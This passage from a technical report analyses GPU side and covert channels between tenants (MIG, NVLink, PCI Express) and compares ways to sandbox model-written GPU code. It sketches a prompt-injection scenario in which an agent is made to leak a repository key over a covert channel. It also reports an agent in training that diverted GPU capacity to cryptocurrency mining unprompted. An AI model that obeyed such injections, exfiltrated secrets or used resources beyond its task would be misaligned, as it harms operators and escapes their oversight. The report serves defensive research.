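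A channel that carries 7,500 bits per second can send a 256-bit cryptographic key in about 0.03 seconds. Sending the weights of a one-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost 25 days. The channel is therefore a serious risk for passwords, keys, source code and documents, but a slow way to steal a large model.

### What a spy can learn from PAGE404

In a side-channel attack, the spy can use only the signal that the victim's normal work produces, because no sender is cooperating with it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded this signal for known programs, trained classifiers on the recordings, and tested whether the classifiers could identify the same programs from new recordings.

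Researchers used the counters to identify, with about 94% accuracy, which of ten GPU workloads a victim was running. But they had changed the victims' code to allocate ordinary host memory, because the counters do not track data already in GPU memory. The method would reveal much less about the many CUDA programs that copy their data to the GPU before using it.

The driver delays worked on a wider range of programs. The researchers used them to identify 25 sample CUDA programs and 20 language models, with about 94% accuracy for each group. They also identified 25 CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim was not using the GPU. A spy could therefore target tenants on the same machine whose sandboxes have no GPU access.

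The paper attributes the CPU result to a lock that protects a process's map of its own memory. This explanation seems incomplete, because Linux gives each process its own such lock, and the spy and the victim are separate processes. Some other shared resource is probably involved too. This doesn't change the measured accuracy, but a fix aimed only at that lock might not stop the leak.

In another test, the spy estimated how many tokens (pieces of text) the victim had processed with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. Longer answers take longer to generate, so the spy looked for when the victim's program began to shut down. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average, for prompts and answers that totalled between 23 and 146 tokens.

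The conditions in this test favoured the spy. The model handled one request at a time, and its program ended after each answer. A server that keeps running between requests would not give the spy such a clear signal of when an answer ended. The test recordings also appear to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings.

### The dispute with NVIDIA

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leaked information is coarse and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink.

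Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that this overlooks their threat model, because the attack does not require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They add that tenants on machines with several GH200s can still affect each other through the driver and memory management.

The researchers are right about NVLink, since the two instances in their experiments share counters and driver code. NVIDIA's point that the information is coarse is fair for the side channels, which mostly reveal which program is running and roughly how much text a model processed. The paper also describes these attacks as mainly coarse, but suggests that a spy might be able to count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%.

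The point does not apply to the covert channels, because a sender can transmit any data it can read, however detailed. An operator who relies on MIG to stop a compromised sandbox from leaking secrets should therefore treat PAGE404 as a security problem, regardless of how NVIDIA classifies it.

### Other parts that tenants share

PAGE404 depends on hardware specific to the GH200, but researchers have found leaks between MIG instances on more common GPUs too.

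**The address-translation cache.** A GPU keeps recent page-table entries in a series of caches so it does not have to look up every address in memory. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that MIG did not divide the last of these caches between tenants on the A30 and A100. A memory access took under 850 clock cycles when the translation was cached and usually more than 1,250 when it was not, a difference that a receiver can easily measure.

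The covert channel carried 31.5 kilobits per second with an error rate of 0.21%. Used as a side channel, the same leak identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a victim was using, with 100% accuracy. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has mitigated the leak on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The finding still matters for operators using A30s or A100s.

A memory barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Gu and colleagues found that a barrier in one MIG instance slightly slows certain reads in all the others, even though each instance has its own part of the cache. On the H100 and H200, launching any GPU program triggers barriers, so a spy can detect when a victim launches one.

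The slowdown was about 0.7%, but it was steady enough to measure. The spy identified 20 language models with about 94% accuracy. For one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the spy determined the exact number of tokens in answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. On the A30 and A100, launching a GPU program does not trigger barriers, so these side-channel attacks failed there, although the covert channel still worked.

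NVIDIA has said that its confidential-computing design mitigates cache side channels. Gu and colleagues could not check this for MIG, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported MIG and confidential computing together. NVIDIA told them that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly, which weakens the side-channel signal. NVIDIA gave no details of a fix for Hopper.

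**Page faults and virtual GPUs.** Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver does not remove every channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that MIGraine, an attack by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, lets an attacker spy across MIG instances through contention over page faults, even under MIG-backed vGPU, the strongest of NVIDIA's sharing modes. Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated two side-channel attacks between virtual machines through the address-translation caches of virtualized NVIDIA GPUs.

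MIG instances share the GPU's PCI Express link to the host. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a covert channel on this link that carried 6.8 kilobits per second with a 3.3% error rate. They also identified which of 12 language models a victim was running, with 93.75% accuracy. That attack required some of the model's weights to be kept in host memory and repeatedly copied to the GPU. A model that fits in GPU memory produces much less traffic to observe.

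Miao and colleagues found other channels in the GPU's memory clock and in its video and image processors. They demonstrated these channels under MPS, which does not divide this hardware. The channels carried only 0.5 to 2 bits per second, but 2 bits per second is enough to send a 256-bit key in about two minutes. The researchers also used the video decoder to identify which of 40 websites a user was visiting, with 89% accuracy.

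**Links between GPUs.** Tenants with separate GPUs can also affect each other. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) built a covert channel over NVLink that carried 70.59 kilobits per second with a 4.78% error rate. The sender and receiver used different GPUs but ran in the same virtual machine or on the same shared server.

Researchers also found a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud whose GPUs remained connected by an NVLink that neither tenant was using. By reading traffic counters, a spy could identify which of 50 3D characters a victim was rendering, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false identifications) above 88%. The spy had to install an older driver that allowed access to the counters, but the attack worked regardless of the victim's driver. With passthrough, each tenant chooses the driver in its own virtual machine, so an operator cannot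 rely on a restriction in the newest driver to prevent the attack.

The experiments used the older P100 and V100 GPUs, and the researchers left newer versions of NVLink for future work. Cutting the NVLink connection between GPUs may not fully isolate them, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between GPUs through host memory.

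The table compares the covert channels. The capacities come from the formula above, except that Gu and colleagues calculated their own.

| Source | Shared part | Position of sender and receiver | GPUs tested | Capacity, kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page counters | Separate MIG instances | GH200 | 7.5 (11 with two sets) |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver | Separate MIG instances | GH200 | 6.1, in about half of runs |
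| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Address-translation cache | Separate MIG instances | A30, A100 | 31 |
| Gu and colleagues | Effects of memory barriers | Separate MIG instances | H100 | 1.6 |
| Miao and colleagues | PCI Express link | Separate MIG instances | A100 | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | NVLink | Separate GPUs, same machine or virtual machine | P100, V100 | 51 |

### What a spy needs and what a covert channel needs

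Both kinds of attacker have to run code on the same GPU as the other tenant, or on a connected one. This may not be hard on a shared service. Zhang and colleagues (2023) opened several accounts with a commercial provider, Puzl Cloud, and got three of them onto a single A100.

A spy then needs a victim whose use of the shared part depends on the secret. It also needs recordings of programs the victim is likely to run, preferably from the same type of GPU, for comparison. It can learn only what the victim's activity reveals, so it might identify a model but usually could not read a password.

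A covert channel needs a sender running inside the sandbox that holds the secret and a cooperating receiver running somewhere the attacker can collect the data. Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework that a victim installs.

Model-written code makes it easier to place a sender. An attacker could use a prompt injection or a malicious package to make an agent run the sender in a sandbox that contains private data. If the attacker had also rented a sandbox with internet access on the same GPU, blocking the first sandbox's network access would not stop the leak. This scenario combines known techniques, but none of these papers demonstrates it with an AI agent.

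Covert channels matter most when an operator gives untrusted code access to valuable data and relies on isolation to keep that data inside. They matter less if the sandbox holds no secrets or can already send data anywhere.

### From the laboratory to busy machines

Noise from other tenants disrupts some covert channels more than others. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues (2023), because they tested their channel on a commercial cloud. The channel's transmission rate barely changed when a third tenant trained an image-recognition model on the same A100. When the training ran in the sender's own instance, the rate fell from 31.4 to 25.4 kilobits per second and the error rate doubled to 0.47%. The earlier caches can cover up to 64 GB of memory, so ordinary programs rarely need the shared cache and create little noise there.

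A channel that uses memory barriers is more sensitive to noise, because every program launch produces barriers. Gu and colleagues measured a capacity of 1.57 kilobits per second on a quiet GPU. Capacity fell to 1.30 with one other workload launching 1,000 GPU programs a second, and to 0.77 with two workloads each launching 3,000 a second. Even at the lowest rate, the channel could send a 256-bit key in about a third of a second.

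PAGE404's main experiments involved only two parties, either an attacker and a victim or a sender and a receiver. The driver channel was already unreliable in that setting and would probably get worse with more tenants. The counter channel might degrade less, unless other tenants also used host memory heavily and took over the same counters.

The sender in a covert channel can generally adapt to noise by slowing down, repeating data or adding more error correction. Zhang and colleagues (2023) eliminated errors on the commercial cloud at 17.5 kilobits per second by pausing between bits, as long as the sender's instance was not also training a model. Operators should therefore expect covert channels to work on many busy machines, though more slowly than in the laboratory.

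The results for spies are less likely to hold in real use. A spy cannot ask the victim to repeat anything, and with several other tenants on the GPU, it may not know which of them caused a delay. The classifiers also chose from short lists of known programs, while a real victim may run an unlisted program or a modified version of a listed one.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from one provider's GH200 and tested it on another provider's, which had different driver and CUDA versions. It identified the model correctly in 72% of the recordings, compared with 5% expected from guessing among the 20 models and 94% in the test on a single system. The two tests used different classifiers, so the change of provider may not explain the whole drop from 94% to 72%.

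Estimating an answer's length is also harder when a model handles several requests together. Gu and colleagues note that a spy might then see a set of answer lengths without knowing which prompt each belongs to. They argue that people are more likely to use MIG for small jobs that handle one request at a time. This is plausible for personal use, but a service answering many agents at once would probably combine their requests.

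Some of the clearest signals appear when a program starts and loads a model. An operator that creates a new sandbox for each task repeats this step constantly, which may help a spying tenant.

### Partitioning and other defences

The most direct defence is to divide the resources that tenants still share. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG instance its own group of page counters, which would require new hardware, and changing the driver so that one instance's requests do not delay another's. vGPU would separate the drivers, but the GH200 does not support it, and the researchers warn that the delays might move to the vGPU manager.

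Giving each instance a fixed share of the PCI Express link would slow large transfers, because an instance could not use capacity that the others left idle. Miao and colleagues suggest adjusting the shares over time, which might preserve more of the speed, but they did not test this.

Until the hardware changes, an operator can add noise to the channel. Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a spare MIG instance to watch the shared address-translation cache and flood it whenever activity looked suspicious. This disrupted their covert channel without slowing other tenants, and a training job took about 79 minutes with or without the defense. But the defense uses power constantly and takes up an instance that the operator could otherwise rent out.

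Gu and colleagues suggest that tenants could use a similar defence by renting a second instance to issue random memory barriers. Combining many short GPU programs into a few longer ones would also give a spy less to observe, but would take a lot of engineering.

Operators can also restrict the tools that attackers use for measurement. For example, blocking access to NVIDIA's monitoring interface would stop a spy program from reading how busy the video decoder is, but not from timing its own work. Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest making the GPU's clock less precise, but agents that write fast GPU programs need accurate timing to test them.

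These attacks are difficult to detect. Some proposed detectors use the GPU's performance counters, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG divides those counters between instances, so a detector in one instance would probably miss an attacker in another. A monitor on the host with access to every instance might work better.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the channels inside the GPU, but the PCI Express, NVLink and host-memory channels may remain. An operator that has to share GPUs can limit sharing to sandboxes with access to the same secrets and network destinations. A covert channel between two such sandboxes would give an attacker little beyond what either one already provides.

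## Combining the defences

Suppose a model spends a night tuning a GPU program unsupervised. It rewrites the program, compiles it, checks its output and measures its speed hundreds of times. Its sandbox holds the company's source code and a key to the code repository. The model then reads a malicious instruction planted in a package's documentation and starts working for an attacker.

The attacker can read the source code and the key immediately, because both are inside the sandbox. What else the attacker can reach depends largely on where the operator has put the GPU.

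### One task in five arrangements

In an ordinary container with a whole GPU, the model's commands go directly to the driver in the host's kernel. One exploitable driver flaw is enough to take over the host and every other sandbox on it. On cards vulnerable to Rowhammer, corrupted GPU memory can lead to the same result. This arrangement is the least burdensome to run, since it adds almost no overhead and the operator can install a new driver as soon as NVIDIA releases it.

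With gVisor, the attacker needs either a driver flaw in a command that nvproxy forwards or an attack that starts in GPU memory, which gVisor probably does not stop. The main drawback is having to wait for gVisor to support each patched driver.

In a virtual machine with its own GPU, either kind of attack gives the attacker control of the guest's operating-system kernel. This gains the attacker little, because they have already read the guest's secrets and still need another flaw to take over the host. A hostile guest may still be able to hang the whole host machine. The main drawbacks are that memory must be reserved for the virtual machine and that its GPU sits idle while the model is generating its next response.

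MIG partitioning lets several agents tune programs on one GPU at once. If the agents run in containers, they share the host's driver, so one driver flaw exposes them all. Timing leaks matter most in this setup, because a covert channel could carry the repository key to a program in a neighbouring partition. A program tuned on a seventh of a GPU also may not be the fastest on a whole one.

The operator can also put the sandbox on a machine without a GPU. The model works there and submits each version of its program to a separate GPU worker, which runs it and returns the results. A driver flaw or corrupted GPU memory compromises the worker, while the source code and the key stay on the sandbox machine.

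The table shows what an attacker gains in each arrangement, assuming that the sandbox has a whole GPU (except in the MIG row) and that the separate worker runs one job at a time. Asterisks mark inferred entries.

| Arrangement | From a driver flaw | From corrupted GPU memory, on vulnerable cards | From a timing leak | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's operating-system kernel* | Host's operating-system kernel* | Data leaked over links between GPUs | Few |
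| gVisor | Host's operating-system kernel, if nvproxy forwards the command | Host's operating-system kernel* | Data leaked over links between GPUs* | Delayed driver updates |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Guest's operating-system kernel* | Guest's operating-system kernel* | Data leaked over links between GPUs | Idle GPU, reserved memory, slower start |
| Container on a MIG partition | Host's operating-system kernel, and so every partition* | Unknown | Data leaked between partitions | Fixed partition sizes, less representative timings* |
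| Separate GPU worker | The worker* | The worker* | Little* | Queueing, extra machines, less direct debugging |

Many of the table's cells rest on inference because researchers usually attack the driver or the GPU's memory from an ordinary process, not from inside a sandbox. The inference about driver flaws in containers is the strongest, because the flaws that Quarkslab found can be triggered with only the device files that a container exposes. The cells for the virtual machine and the worker depend more on the operator's setup.

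### Running the program on a separate worker

Several teams that train models to write GPU programs already run the generated code on separate workers. In Dai and colleagues' system, the agent compiles its code in a Docker sandbox and uses prepared scripts to send it to a pool of 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs for checking and profiling. *LEAP* (2026) describes training on a server with eight B200s while two other servers, with A100s, run the generated CUDA code. *MusaCoder* (2026), on programs for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, describes building each program on one set of machines and executing it on another set, which has GPUs.

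These teams mainly wanted speed and reliable measurements. Dai and colleagues cite stable timings and guaranteed GPU memory, and the *MusaCoder* team wanted to avoid leaving GPUs idle while programs compile. But the design also makes strong isolation less expensive, because many agents can share a pool without any two running on the same GPU at once, and a GPU can serve another agent while the first is not using it.

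*Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a system that allows only one task per GPU, because other work would distort the timings. The same rule removes the timing channels inside the GPU. The system also recovers automatically from the crashes that model-written programs often cause.

The submitted program is still hostile, however, and it can attack the real GPU and driver it runs on. *MusaCoder*'s workers start each job in its own subprocess, and Dai and colleagues describe their isolation as process-level. Separate processes can keep one job's crash from ending other jobs, but they still use the host's driver and operating-system kernel. The worker therefore needs its own sandbox, preferably a virtual machine with its own GPU.

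With this arrangement, an attacker takes over a less valuable machine. A worker needs the submitted program, a reference program and some test data, but not the source code, the repository key or internet access. The operator can also reset the worker and rebuild it from a clean image without interrupting the agent, whose files are on the other machine.

Blocking the worker's outbound connections is essential. Otherwise, the attacker could put the stolen key in a submission and have the worker send it out, even if the agent's own sandbox had no internet access.

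The operator should also be suspicious of the results, because an attacker who controls the worker could report false speeds or hide instructions in an error message for the agent to read. Rerunning the final program on a freshly rebuilt worker would expose false timings from a compromised one.

How much an attacker can do on the worker also depends on what the worker accepts. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a service that takes reference code, optimised code and a choice of GPU, then compiles the code, compares the two outputs and measures the running time. If a service like this accepts CPU code as well as GPU code, the attacker can send the driver any ioctl that the worker's sandbox allows. Such submissions seem to be common. *MusaCoder* reports that its model often cheated by calling PyTorch's ready-made routines, which it could do only because its submissions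 included CPU code.

A stricter worker could accept only the GPU program and launch it from trusted code. The attacker could then no longer choose which ioctls to send, which should rule out most attacks on the driver. Rowhammer would also become harder, because the published attacks depend on controlling how the driver allocates memory. However, this restriction would prevent the model from tuning the CPU code around its program. No one appears to have tested it as a defence.

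The main drawback for the model is that it has to wait in a queue and cannot use a debugger or profiler directly on the GPU. *Dr. Kernel* makes up for some of this by returning summaries of each program's performance.

Other designers keep the GPU in the sandbox. In *Metal Sandbox* (2026), coding agents have direct access to an Apple GPU, and Apple's App Sandbox restricts which files each agent can use. These file restrictions do not check GPU commands, so the host's safety depends on Apple's driver. The research on NVIDIA's driver gives little indication of how safe Apple's driver is.

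### What services and evaluation groups use

Customers of the two largest services examined here cannot combine a microVM with a GPU. According to Modal's *Sandboxes*, the cloud company offers both gVisor and virtual machines but supports GPUs only with gVisor. Google's GKE Sandbox has the same restriction. Adding a GPU therefore means accepting a weaker boundary around the code that uses it.

Google Cloud warns customers that gVisor "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities". Modal's *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes* claims that gVisor blocks attacks on the host's operating-system kernel because it never passes a program's system calls through to the host. Customers should not rely on this claim for GPU sandboxes, where nvproxy makes matching ioctl calls to the host's driver.

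Google's arrangement has a second barrier, because the machines that run these sandboxes are virtual machines, to which Google generally gives GPUs by passthrough. An attacker who exploits the driver through gVisor would take over the customer's virtual machine and any other sandboxes in it, but would still have to escape that virtual machine to reach Google's physical host. Google also requires each cluster to have some machines without GKE Sandbox, so that system services can run apart from untrusted code.

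E2B does not offer GPUs, even to customers who run its sandboxes in their own cloud accounts. Its sandboxes have internet access, so a customer could run the agent there and send the GPU work to a worker elsewhere.

Northflank lists Vercel's sandboxes and Fly.io's Sprites as CPU-only too, because both use Firecracker. Northflank sells competing GPU sandboxes, so its comparison is worth checking against each company's own documents. Docker offers GPU passthrough for its coding-agent sandboxes, but only on x86-64 Linux machines and only after the user turns on two experimental settings.

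AI evaluation groups use several of these arrangements. Meridian Labs documents an extension that uses Modal to run sandboxes for Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. These sandboxes use gVisor, and the evaluator can block all network access. *DeltaML-Bench*, described at the start, gives each agent an H100 in a Docker container. That may be reasonable for a benchmark of ordinary research tasks on an isolated machine, but it would be a poor choice for testing how well a model can hack.

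### How quickly fixes arrive

A strong sandbox protects less if its operator leaves known flaws unpatched. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long five sandbox products took to adopt security fixes. They did not test GPU access or NVIDIA's driver, so their results only indirectly indicate the delays to expect with GPUs.

The developers of the underlying software released fixes quickly. The runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor developers almost always released a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public.

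Some products built on this software were much slower to update it. By May 2026, Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and skipped 12 releases, one of which fixed a flaw that could let a guest escape to the host. The default set-up for self-hosted E2B had kept the same version of Firecracker for 399 days, and had gone at least 44 days without the fix for the serious flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI mode. Outsiders could not tell which version E2B's own cloud service used.

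Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five products but was up to date, because it gets runc through Docker's regular releases. An operator therefore cannot use the strength of a product's isolation to judge how quickly it receives fixes.

GPU sandboxes could take even longer to patch, because the operator also has to update NVIDIA's driver and often the Container Toolkit. gVisor's early fixes do not help with flaws in NVIDIA's code. Once a fix is available, Modal aims to apply it within 24 hours for critical flaws and within a week for high-severity ones. NVIDIA scored the worst driver flaw of May 2026 at 8.8, which counts as high severity, so Modal's target would allow a week for it. Modal does not give figures for how often it meets these targets.

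### Why confidential computing solves a different problem

Confidential computing, which NVIDIA's GPUs have supported since the Hopper generation, protects a tenant from the host, whereas a sandbox for model-written code has to do the opposite.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how the system works on an H100. The tenant runs a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host cannot use. The host passes the GPU through to this virtual machine. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on further keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because an attacker who controls the host could otherwise read or change it. The GPU can also produce a signed report that helps the tenant check that the GPU is genuine.

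*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, virtual machine software and firmware. The design trusts the tenant's virtual machine, which has full authority to configure the GPU. In a sandbox for model-written code, the hostile program runs inside that trusted virtual machine. Encryption does not limit what the program can do to the GPU or send to the host, and it may prevent the operator from inspecting the virtual machine's memory for signs of an attack. The design also does not try to guarantee that the virtual machine stays available.

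The virtual machine and the IOMMU still protect the host, but ordinary passthrough provides both. Confidential computing might add one benefit for the guest. It protects the GPU's messages to the driver, which GPUBreach forges, with keys that the attacker's GPU program should not have. It is not known whether this would stop the attack.

A company that rents GPUs to run its agents may need both kinds of protection. Confidential computing could keep its model weights private from the cloud provider, while a sandbox inside the virtual machine contains the agents.

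### Practical measures, by what they stop

This list starts with measures that prevent an attacker from taking over the host, followed by measures that protect other tenants, and then measures that limit the damage.

1. Install driver updates promptly, in the guest as well if the driver runs there. This removes known driver flaws, the most direct route out of a container or gVisor. The toolkit, the sandbox software and the host's operating-system kernel need updates too.
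2. Start every sandbox from a fixed image that the agent cannot change. This blocks the toolkit flaws of 2024 and 2025 even before the operator installs the fix, and it does not slow the GPU.
3. Turn on the IOMMU. It keeps the GPU out of host memory that it has no reason to use, and passthrough is unsafe without it. It does not stop GPUBreach.
4. Turn on ECC for cards with GDDR6 memory. It stops Rowhammer attacks that rely on single bit flips, and it makes the remaining ones much slower.
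5. Give each GPU to one tenant at a time. This prevents most timing leaks and keeps one tenant's faulty program from ending another's work. It is usually the most expensive measure, unless agents take turns on a pool of workers.
6. Reset the GPU between users and rebuild the machine's disk from a clean image. This removes most of what one user could leave for the next, but it does not repair altered GPU firmware.
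7. Keep credentials off the GPU host. This does not prevent an attack, but it limits what an attacker gains from one.
8. Limit how long each sandbox can run, how much it can use and where it can connect.

An operator may overlook some of the ways credentials can reach a sandbox. Cloud machines often have a metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine and sometimes access to other services. Google Cloud recommends blocking it, because a malicious program could use it to learn the project's ID and the machine's name and location. On Modal, customers can pass secrets to a sandbox as environment variables or add an identity token for other services. Any code in the sandbox can read the secrets and the token, so a sandbox for GPU work should have each only if the task requires it.

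Limits on GPU use matter even if the attacker never escapes the sandbox, because GPU time is valuable. *Let It Flow* (2025), from an Alibaba-affiliated team, reports that an agent in training diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining without being told to. Modal suggests watching for sudden increases in processor, memory or network use as possible signs of mining. Heavy GPU use looks normal during a tuning job, so unexpected network connections are probably a better warning sign.

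A time limit is more dependable than an idle limit. Modal stops a sandbox after five minutes by default, and customers can raise that limit to 24 hours. They can also set a sandbox to stop when it is idle, but Modal counts it as active while any command is running, so a mining program would keep the sandbox running until the time limit.
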